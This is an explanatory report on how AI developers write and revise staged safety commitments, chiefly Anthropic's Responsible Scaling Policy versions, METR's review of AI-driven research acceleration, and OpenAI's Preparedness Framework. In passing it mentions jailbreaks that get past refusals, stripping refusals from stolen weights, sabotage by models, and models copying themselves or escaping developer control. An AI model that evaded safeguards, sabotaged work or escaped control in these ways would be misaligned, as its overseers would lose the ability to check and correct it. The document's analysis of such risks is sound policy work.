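# How AI developers make, keep and revise staged safety commitments

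## What is a staged safety commitment, and what counts as revising it?

A staged safety commitment is a public promise by a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) to take on more duties, in steps, as its models become more capable. The early steps cover models that exist or that the company expects soon. Companies have often put off writing the later steps, which cover models that nobody has built. The promises mostly concern severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The first was the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies as of December 2025. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were by then on a second or third version.

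### The if-then form

Most of these promises are if-then commitments, meaning that if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguard Y in place before going on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through one example in detail in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer.

The "if" is a model that can coach a novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, such as a biological weapon. Karnofsky's rough threshold is something like a 10 percent chance or better of success, with the model's help, for a novice who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise in the subject. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably keeps even a determined person from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to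 steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

The rule needs both parts. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding phrasings that get past the training ("jailbreaks"). Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can also remove the refusals with further training.

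A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a duty begins. Finding out whether a model has reached one is hard. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and a laboratory and see whether they produce a weapon, but nobody will run it. Testers can substitute a harmless pathogen, at some expense, but most tests simply ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly probably could not replace an expert adviser, but a good result tells testers little except that they can no longer rule out the danger.

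For this reason developers try to set the warning point below the threshold. In its 2023 policy Anthropic measured the gap in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that a model would have taken to train without later improvements in technique. It aimed for tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at the threshold, and it promised to run them after every fourfold increase and every three months. A model just short of the warning point at one test could therefore pass it by at most a factor of four before the next, and would still be at least a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. This margin depends on the tests giving a warning at the level their designers intended.

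Developers also set their thresholds against different baselines. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR quotes it, compares the help a novice gets from the model with the tools available in 2021. In 2023, Anthropic used search engines and textbooks as its baseline and excluded other companies' language models, arguing that a rival's dangerous product does not make one's own acceptable.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as filtering dangerous requests, protecting the weights against theft or monitoring how people use the model. A developer's safety framework is the document that sets out its thresholds, safeguards and decision procedures. Each company has its own name for this document, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The contents also vary. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's count, nine have capability thresholds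 and eight have conditions for halting development. All twelve have terms on how the developer may update the document.

### Where the promises came from

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what each major model can and cannot do, study risks to society, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change. Commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then released, and the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same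 issues. The commitments had no thresholds or later steps, but Anthropic added both in its own policy that September. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens, and promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than the safeguards for their level. In May 2024 sixteen companies made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, commits each company to setting thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explaining how it would stay below them, and publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not bring below the threshold. The signatories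 could change their approach if they publicly explained why.

### Why developers left the later steps open

In 2023 nobody could write the tests for a model of 2026, and Anthropic acknowledged the problem. It pointed out that the highest biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens, which a laboratory can study before writing the rules. The higher AI Safety Levels dealt with systems that did not yet exist, so the company would be "building the airplane while flying it". It defined level 2, where it placed its current models, and level 3, the next step up. It left level 4 undefined but promised to define that level's warning signs before it trained any level-3 model. It also published a guess at what level 4 might involve, but cautioned that the final version would probably look very different.

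Staging had a political use as well. People who expected dangerous models within a year or two could sign the same text as people who thought such models would never arrive, because if they never did, the promise would require little beyond the testing. Staging also gave a company's security and safety teams something to plan towards.

The fullest defence of the approach dates from the end of 2024. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared AI with nuclear power and medicines, where operators can put numbers on a limited set of known dangers. Risk management of that quality, he argued, could take decades to develop for AI, and the evidence it needs might not exist until the dangerous models did. So the realistic alternative to a rough promise was no promise at all for some time. He proposed to treat early commitments as software companies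 treat a first product: release something basic, notice what goes wrong, and keep improving it. He could cite the companies' own descriptions. Google DeepMind had called its framework exploratory, OpenAI had marked its own "Beta", and Anthropic had written of a "current best guess". Critics, he thought, would do better to ask how often a company revised its text, and whether it listed its open questions and eventually resolved them, than to complain about a lack of rigour. His own complaint at the time was that companies had published too few revisions. (Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

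That complaint is out of date, because Anthropic alone had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026. The claim about ignorance has held up better. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still admits that the company cannot specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough.

The product analogy is the weaker part of the argument. When a company ships a bad product, customers complain and it loses money until it fixes the fault. But weakening a safety promise may save the company money, and most of the people put at risk are not its customers. Frequent revision is therefore good only if the revisions improve the commitments, which the number of revisions alone doesn't show.

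### Five events that people run together

A developer that departs from something it once said has sometimes neither broken a promise, as critics tend to say, nor made an update, as the company tends to say. Suppose a developer called Northmere has this text in force from January: "Before we release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, outside experts will spend 100 hours trying to get past its filters. By 1 June we will publish our test for the next threshold." It also says it hopes to monitor all internal use of its models by December.

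| Event | What Northmere does | What happens to the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | In March it announces that 60 hours will do. In May it releases a model after 60 hours. | The text changes first, and the conduct fits the new text. |
| Breach | It releases the model after 60 hours, with the 100-hour rule still in force. | The conduct violates the text. |
| Missed deadline | It publishes the test on 1 August. | Northmere does what it promised, two months late. |
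| Reinterpretation | It runs ten automated attack programs for ten hours each and counts this as 100 expert hours. | The words stay the same and their meaning shifts. |
| Unmet goal | December comes, and half of the internal use still goes unmonitored. | Northmere never promised this. |

A revision differs from a breach only in timing. On these definitions, Northmere could announce the 60-hour rule on the morning of the release and still commit no breach. A developer that can revise its commitments freely never has to breach one, so the revision clause, which says who may change a commitment, when and with what notice, matters a great deal. Anthropic's 2023 clause required board approval for a change, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic also had to publish a change before acting on it, but the clause set no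 minimum interval between the two. Revision here includes strengthening a commitment as well as weakening it, so raising Northmere's requirement to 150 hours would also have been a revision.

A missed deadline also violates the text if the date was part of the promise. It deserves a separate name because the company can still do what it promised, and because the harm depends on what the company did in the meantime. The delay did little harm unless Northmere trained a model near the next threshold between June and August, in which case it did so without the test that should have detected such a model.

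Reinterpretation is the hardest of the five for an outsider to see, because no new document appears. Vague wording makes it easier. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the text of the commitments gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own before they could score companies. Someone has to interpret ambiguous wording, and under its 2026 policy Anthropic assigns those judgment calls to a named officer.

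Goals are easy to confuse with promises because the two often appear in the same document. In 2026 Anthropic described the targets in its published safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Missing one of these targets is a reason to doubt the company's planning, and perhaps its priorities, but it is not a breach. Moving an item from the list of promises to the list of goals, however, loosens the commitment and counts as a revision, even if the item's wording stays the same.

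A competitor clause, which makes a duty depend on what rival developers do, can also make permitted conduct look like a breach. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment gives a sample clause that lets the developer stop complying if someone outside the commitments is close to building a more capable model. A developer that then goes ahead has kept its commitment, because the commitment never covered that case. Anthropic's first policy had a much narrower exception, which applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading toward imminent global catastrophe, and required consultation with governments.

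### Why a sincere promise can fail

A teacher announces a test for Friday so that the class will study. By Friday the pupils have studied, and the test would only create marking, so the teacher would rather cancel it. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a plan is best for its maker when announced but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. It can happen even if the teacher was sincere and nothing unexpected has happened since. But pupils who expect the test to be cancelled will not study.

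A promise to hold back an AI model can have the same structure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gains 10 in goodwill from governments, staff and customers by making the promise, and will lose 6 by holding back later. On the day of the announcement, the whole plan is worth 4 to the developer, and it can sincerely intend to keep the promise. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer already has the goodwill, and only the loss of 6 is still to come. It will then want to revise the promise unless revising would lose it more than 6 in some other way, for instance by damaging its reputation.

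This differs from the revisions Karnofsky had in mind, in which a company changes the text of its commitment because it has learned something. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a developer under commercial pressure will usually have learned something too, and will give that as its reason.

The cost of holding back can rise above 6 through entrenchment, which means that revenue, contracts, users and investors depend on continued deployment. If the cost rises to 30, the threat of losing reputation worth 8 is no longer enough to keep the developer to its word. Karnofsky warned in the same primer that voluntary commitments should not be expected, in the long run, to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

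Anthropic had made some provision for this in 2023. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training, and its partners would keep the models they already had during the pause. It also planned to stop supplying a model to new customers, and to check existing uses for serious risks, if the model turned out to be more dangerous than tests had shown. If it found an emergency, it would work quickly on the minimum extra safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers.

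## How did Anthropic's policy change between 2023 and 2026?

Anthropic's is the best documented case, because the company keeps its old texts online and logs each change. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, ends with a changelog covering all nine versions since 19 September 2023. It was apparently still the latest version on 12 November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing newer than an August risk report on the company's policy page. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 reworked the whole policy, while the others made narrower changes, some of them important.

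### Version 2.0 took out the numbers

Anthropic's 2023 policy required testing at three-month and fourfold intervals, a sixfold safety margin, and the use of 1 percent of compute for elicitation, or drawing out everything a model can do. Version 2.0, dated 15 October 2024, kept the fourfold interval, lengthened the three-month interval to six months, and dropped the sixfold margin and the 1 percent requirement. Testers now had to match the effort a real attacker would make and estimate informally how a somewhat larger model would score.

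Anthropic said it loosened the three-month testing schedule because the schedule had made teams test often instead of testing well, and the sixfold safety margin because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how wide the margin should be. Both reasons are plausible, but the changes came just after an internal review found that Anthropic had not fully met either rule. Its latest tests were three days late, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin.

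Other changes loosened the policy. In 2023, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered level-3 safeguards. Under version 2.0, such a model triggered only further tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought that this ability, at the level first described, called for level-3 protection. Anthropic also dropped the level-2 security standard's commitment to guard against distillation, in which a rival trains a copy on a model's answers. It reasoned that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough for distillation to matter.

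Version 2.0 was stricter in two respects. It added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research, and it required written reports on capabilities and safeguards, with criticism from staff and advice from outside experts.

One change is harder to classify. Under the first policy, the board approved a set of tests in advance, and a model counted as below the threshold if it did not trip them. From version 2.0 on, Anthropic had to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. This is stricter because it puts the burden of proof on the company, but the company also judges whether its own case is good enough. It is also harder for an outsider to check whether an argument is adequate than whether a model passed a named test.

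### The promise to define the next level

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025, dropped the 2023 promise to define the warning signs for level 4 before training any level-3 model. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so a rule about levels would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

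This argument has some merit, because a model's skills at biology and AI research may advance at different speeds, leaving no single moment at which "level 4" begins. But the new promise is weaker. Anthropic could keep it by reviewing the list without changing anything, whereas the old promise required a finished definition by a certain point in development.

On its public page about the policy, Anthropic describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and reports the new promise without mentioning the one it replaced, so anyone who read only that page would have missed the change. The changelog in the policy document gives both promises.

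Seven weeks later, on 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level-3 safeguards. By then the promise was no longer in force, and Anthropic had partly fulfilled it. Version 2.1 had added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and had split the AI research threshold into two, with some detail on the safeguards each would need. It had not defined level 4 as a whole. Nine months after the release, Anthropic (2026) still described its higher levels as "largely undefined" in the post that introduced version 3.0.

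Judged at the release date, this was a revision rather than a breach, but the 2023 policy set the deadline at the start of training, and Anthropic had very probably begun training Opus 4 before 31 March. Whether it missed that deadline depends on when it should have known that it was training a level-3 model. The policy's wording doesn't make that clear, partly because version 2.0 had stopped using levels as labels for models, and partly because Anthropic put level-3 safeguards in place as a precaution, without concluding that they were needed.

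Version 2.2 of the policy came on 14 May 2025 and changed one footnote. The level-3 security standard had already excused Anthropic from stopping theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excused it from stopping theft by any sophisticated insider, or by any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. That may be right, but the change still loosened the standard eight days before it first applied to a released model.

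### Version 3.0 replaced the duty to pause

The central pledge had stayed the same through all these changes. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Under that pledge, the company would have to stop if it could not build the safeguards, even if its rivals continued.

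Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, in force from 24 February 2026, splits that pledge in two. For each capability threshold, one column of a table lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies. The next lists measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

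The row on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons illustrates how much the columns differ. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its level-3 ones to more kinds of use, and to send policymakers advice on detecting such threats. The standard in the industry column is a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights, which would probably require the fourth of the five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. Under the old pledge, Anthropic itself had to close gaps of that kind.

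Anthropic gave several reasons for the change, and they differ in strength.

The thresholds turned out to be vaguer than Anthropic had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, which left the company unable to show that they were either safe or dangerous. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before they finish. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but ambiguous evidence could not do that. This explains why the policy had less influence than Anthropic wanted, but it isn't a reason for the company to stop binding itself, because it had handled the ambiguity by adding the safeguards anyway and, by its own account, the burden was reasonable.

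The argument about feasibility and competition is stronger. Anthropic thought that one company might be unable to implement the safeguards for higher levels alone. It cited RAND's judgement that the top security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would need help from national security agencies. Government action had been slow. Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic considered defining levels 4 and 5 so that compliance would be easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

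Anthropic says, however, that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it changed the promise based on a forecast. Revising a pledge openly beforehand is better than breaking it later, but it also means that nobody saw whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge when doing so required a real sacrifice. Some duties to delay remain in an appendix, and they depend mostly on what competitors are doing.

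Version 3.0 loosened what Anthropic must do about risks but required it to disclose more about them. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and on any internal ones that could pose significant further risks. Under the current text, Anthropic must use each report to describe the risk that remains after safeguards, state whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify going on. It must also disclose where its practice departed from the previous report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers' models being dangerous too.

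### The roadmap and its goals

The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. These are goals in the sense described earlier, so missing one does not break a commitment. Anthropic hopes they will still push its teams, as it thinks the old requirements did, and says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because the company cannot reach it.

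The first roadmap included research projects on unconventional ways to secure Anthropic's systems, and central records of all critical development work, which AI would search for threats. It also included checks that Claude behaves as its published constitution describes, and proposals for laws that become stricter as risk grows. By 2 April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had completed two goals by launching the security projects and writing an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for running the projects.

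Anthropic also set a more demanding goal for finding jailbreaks. It pays outsiders who find ways past its filters, and it wanted an internal method at least as good as the programme's hundreds of participants combined. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would achieve this by 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with the outsiders' results against its biological weapons filters between April and September.

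That is a real result on a hard problem, reached early. But Anthropic graded it itself, using its own report on whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate". The goal also covered only filters for chemical and biological weapons, while the matching line in the policy covers deployment safeguards in general.

### Four amendments in five months

Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times by July. The main changes are below, except for the one to the threshold for automated AI research, which needs a longer explanation.

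| Version | Before | After | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | The text did not clearly mention pauses outside the listed scenarios | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit | Readers had found the wording unclear | No new duty |
| 3.2 (29 April) | The Trust had no stated power to call for outside review of a Risk Report | The Trust may request a review, must approve the reviewers and gets regular briefings | None in the changelog | Tighter |
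| 3.3 (26 May) | Threshold for new weapons: significant help towards damage far beyond COVID-19 | A model that can stand in for scarce world-class specialists, where damage could equal COVID-19 or exceed it | To fit the danger more closely | Mixed |
| 3.4 (8 July) | All staff with regular clearance see the unredacted Risk Report | At least 200 employees see it, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions | Company growth and very sensitive material | Looser |
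| 3.4 | No duty to disclose that a public report has redactions | Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, and aims to justify it briefly | Its previous report had already done so | Tighter |
| 3.4 | Reports cover models up to the day of publication | Reports cover models up to a date at most 30 days earlier | More thorough reports, with fewer last-minute additions | Slightly looser |

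The entry for 3.3 is mixed because the threshold now covers smaller catastrophes but requires the model to do more to cause them. The model previously had to "significantly help", but now it has to "functionally substitute for" an expert with skills that perhaps only a few hundred people in the world have.

### What "double the rate of progress" means

Developers worry about AI that speeds up AI research because every other danger could then arrive faster than they can prepare for it. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for this capability more often than any of its other thresholds.

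Version 2.0 of the policy referred only to systems that can significantly advance AI development. Version 2.1 set two levels, a lower one for the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher and an upper one for the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. If a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to set out the main ways in which the model might pursue goals of its own and how the company had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said that this was "increasingly difficult" to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

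Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower level of the research threshold and kept the upper one, which a model would reach if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The lower level's nearest successor is a row on AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out sabotage, so the policy still covers the concern, but with a different trigger.

Readers pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could mean doubling the speed at which models improve or doubling the output of researchers, which is easier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) uses the first meaning. In its example, a developer in an ordinary year uses 3 times as much compute and gets 3 times as much out of each unit through better algorithms, so "effective" scale grows 9-fold (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so effective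 scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

The example also shows why doubling researchers' output is not enough. If compute still grows threefold and AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, algorithmic efficiency must improve 27-fold in the year to reach 81 (3 × 27). At the ordinary rate of threefold a year, that improvement would take three years. Researchers would therefore have to work at least three times as fast, and faster still if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

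Version 3.1 set out two ways to meet the threshold. The first was for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second required that Anthropic "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.

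Version 3.4 made the second route harder to meet. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models, and further acceleration must seem likely rather than just possible. Suppose the best past rate was 9-fold a year, but compute has become scarce and progress without AI would now be only 3-fold a year. AI brings it back up to 9-fold. This counts as doubling under 3.1, because 9-fold is two years of progress at 3-fold a year, but it falls short under 3.4 because it only matches the best past rate.

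Anthropic said it made the change because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and if AI merely offsets a slowdown, progress may continue at the same speed. This reasoning is fair, but the change also makes the duties start later. It took effect one week before the cutoff date for Anthropic's next assessment of itself against the threshold.

### What METR found inside the company

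That assessment appeared in the August 2026 Risk Report, which covered models as of 15 July. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress "by less than a factor of 2", but it was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still called exceeding 2 "plausible".

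METR had been checking this part of Anthropic's reporting since the spring. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February report. The second allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. For the August report, METR had the private version as well as the public one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. He adds that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

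On the same day, METR published a larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. They held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, headcount and the use of AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

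The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also drew on interviews and internal data, and its overall estimate was a factor of around 2, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

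According to Bot Mutiny, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis, and was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The lower figure means that either Anthropic's earlier progress looks slower than it was, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's own estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

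METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Staff had given them with little thought, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and seldom made advances on its own, though there were signs that this would change soon.

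These numbers are close to the policy's threshold but probably a little short of it. If the old rate was 1, the new rate is 2, and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have multiplied it by only about 1.7. At that share, AI would have doubled the rate only if overall progress were about 2.7 times as fast as before, which is within METR's range but well above its central figure. The 80 percent is a guess, so this calculation is not conclusive. The comparison with Anthropic's fastest earlier period is uncertain too, because METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. However, Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the same report and concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed".

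Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because most of the evidence is missing. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered. They mattered a great deal, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The cuts included most of the evidence on whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next twelve months, but its view had changed several times during the work and it was not confident.

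Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and would also show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His safety argument is serious, but it supports the same redactions as the commercial interest does, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing material each reason covers. They do have the judgement of reviewers who saw the evidence, took no payment and, according to thezvi, had not expected to find much acceleration.

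### What Anthropic declared in November

Anthropic reported its own finding in a prospectus, the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

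The day before, Anthropic had written in the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because, since version 3.1, the policy has counted a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one that it observes. Counting expected doublings makes sense because a benchmark trend shows faster research only after the research is done, so a company that waits for the trend will react late.

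However, a finding based on expectation is harder to check. In the filing, Anthropic does not identify the future models, say how much acceleration it expects from them, or give a date. Its forecasts were among the material it had METR leave out. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that a report on where the company stood against its policy would follow within weeks.

Some press reports went further than the filing, in which Anthropic wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications". According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a Gizmodo story, the threshold activated Anthropic's security protocols. The policy's plans for this threshold are largely goals already on the roadmap: the security projects, the central records, the alignment checks and the jailbreak system that Anthropic had finished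 in October. Reaching the threshold does not by itself oblige the company to stop anything, although Anthropic later added a six-week delay to its development of new models, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*.

It is also unclear whether the finding makes external review compulsory. The policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, and a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that "it crosses the threshold". The November finding is about the company's pace, so on a literal reading, even if Anthropic has met the threshold, the policy does not require a review until Anthropic decides that a particular model has crossed it.

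## What have OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI changed in their commitments?

OpenAI has published two versions of its safety framework, compared with Anthropic's nine. But the second version changes most of the duties in the first, and OpenAI's change log omits several of these changes.

### OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, persuasion, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself, escape the company's control or do AI research.

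OpenAI planned to grade each model on each danger as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that grade was high or lower.

OpenAI also said it would repeat the tests whenever a model's effective compute had more than doubled. A Preparedness team would report to management and the board every month, independent auditors would check the test results, and the company would rehearse for emergencies at least once a year. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative and said it would keep refining them.

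### What version 2 changed

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It keeps only two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

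OpenAI dropped the grade for a model with its safeguards in place, calling it a "flawed approach", with some justification. If a team watches accounts and bans anyone who seems to be building a weapon, the danger falls, but the model scores the same on a retest. Under version 2, staff instead write a report on how harm could happen and how well each safeguard prevents it. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the remaining risk is low enough, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. As with Anthropic's switch to written arguments, the new method makes more sense but is harder for outsiders to check.

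OpenAI made some thresholds easier to reach and others harder. The Critical threshold for cyberattacks became easier. In 2023 a model had to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", but since 2025 it has only had to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, as able to find and exploit such flaws across many well-protected systems. Astra might not have met the 2023 wording on software flaws, though under both versions a model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal.

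OpenAI raised its critical threshold for AI research. In 2023, a model met the threshold if it could do AI research fully on its own, for instance by finding a way to double the efficiency of computing power. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, it must either be a superhuman research scientist or speed up progress fivefold for several months, so that an advance that took 20 weeks in 2024 would take four. Anthropic's threshold for the same danger requires only a doubling of the rate of progress.

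In biology, OpenAI removed one of the ways a model could reach each of its two levels, High and Critical. A model no longer reaches High by helping an expert develop a new but fairly weak threat, and no longer reaches Critical by enabling anyone, even someone without basic training, to make a known weapon. OpenAI's change log defines the two levels in general terms and does not point out these changes.

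OpenAI moved self-replication and nuclear and radiological weapons from its main list of dangers to a new list of "research categories", which it studies but which do not carry the same duties. It said that it did not yet understand the threat from self-replication well enough, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It argued that the danger did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It added that much of the problem needed a society-wide response, and that its usage rules already banned using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi rejected this argument and pointed to the old critical level, a model that could persuade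 almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The objection is strong because OpenAI itself described such a model in 2023 as a weapon for controlling nations, and it is hard to see how that could fall short of severe harm.

OpenAI also loosened its routines. It replaced the yearly drills with continuous attempts to break its safeguards, and explained this change in the log. It now gets outside evaluation only if it thinks a release warrants it and a suitable evaluator is available. It also removed the monthly reports and the rule about doubled compute, without mentioning either in the log.

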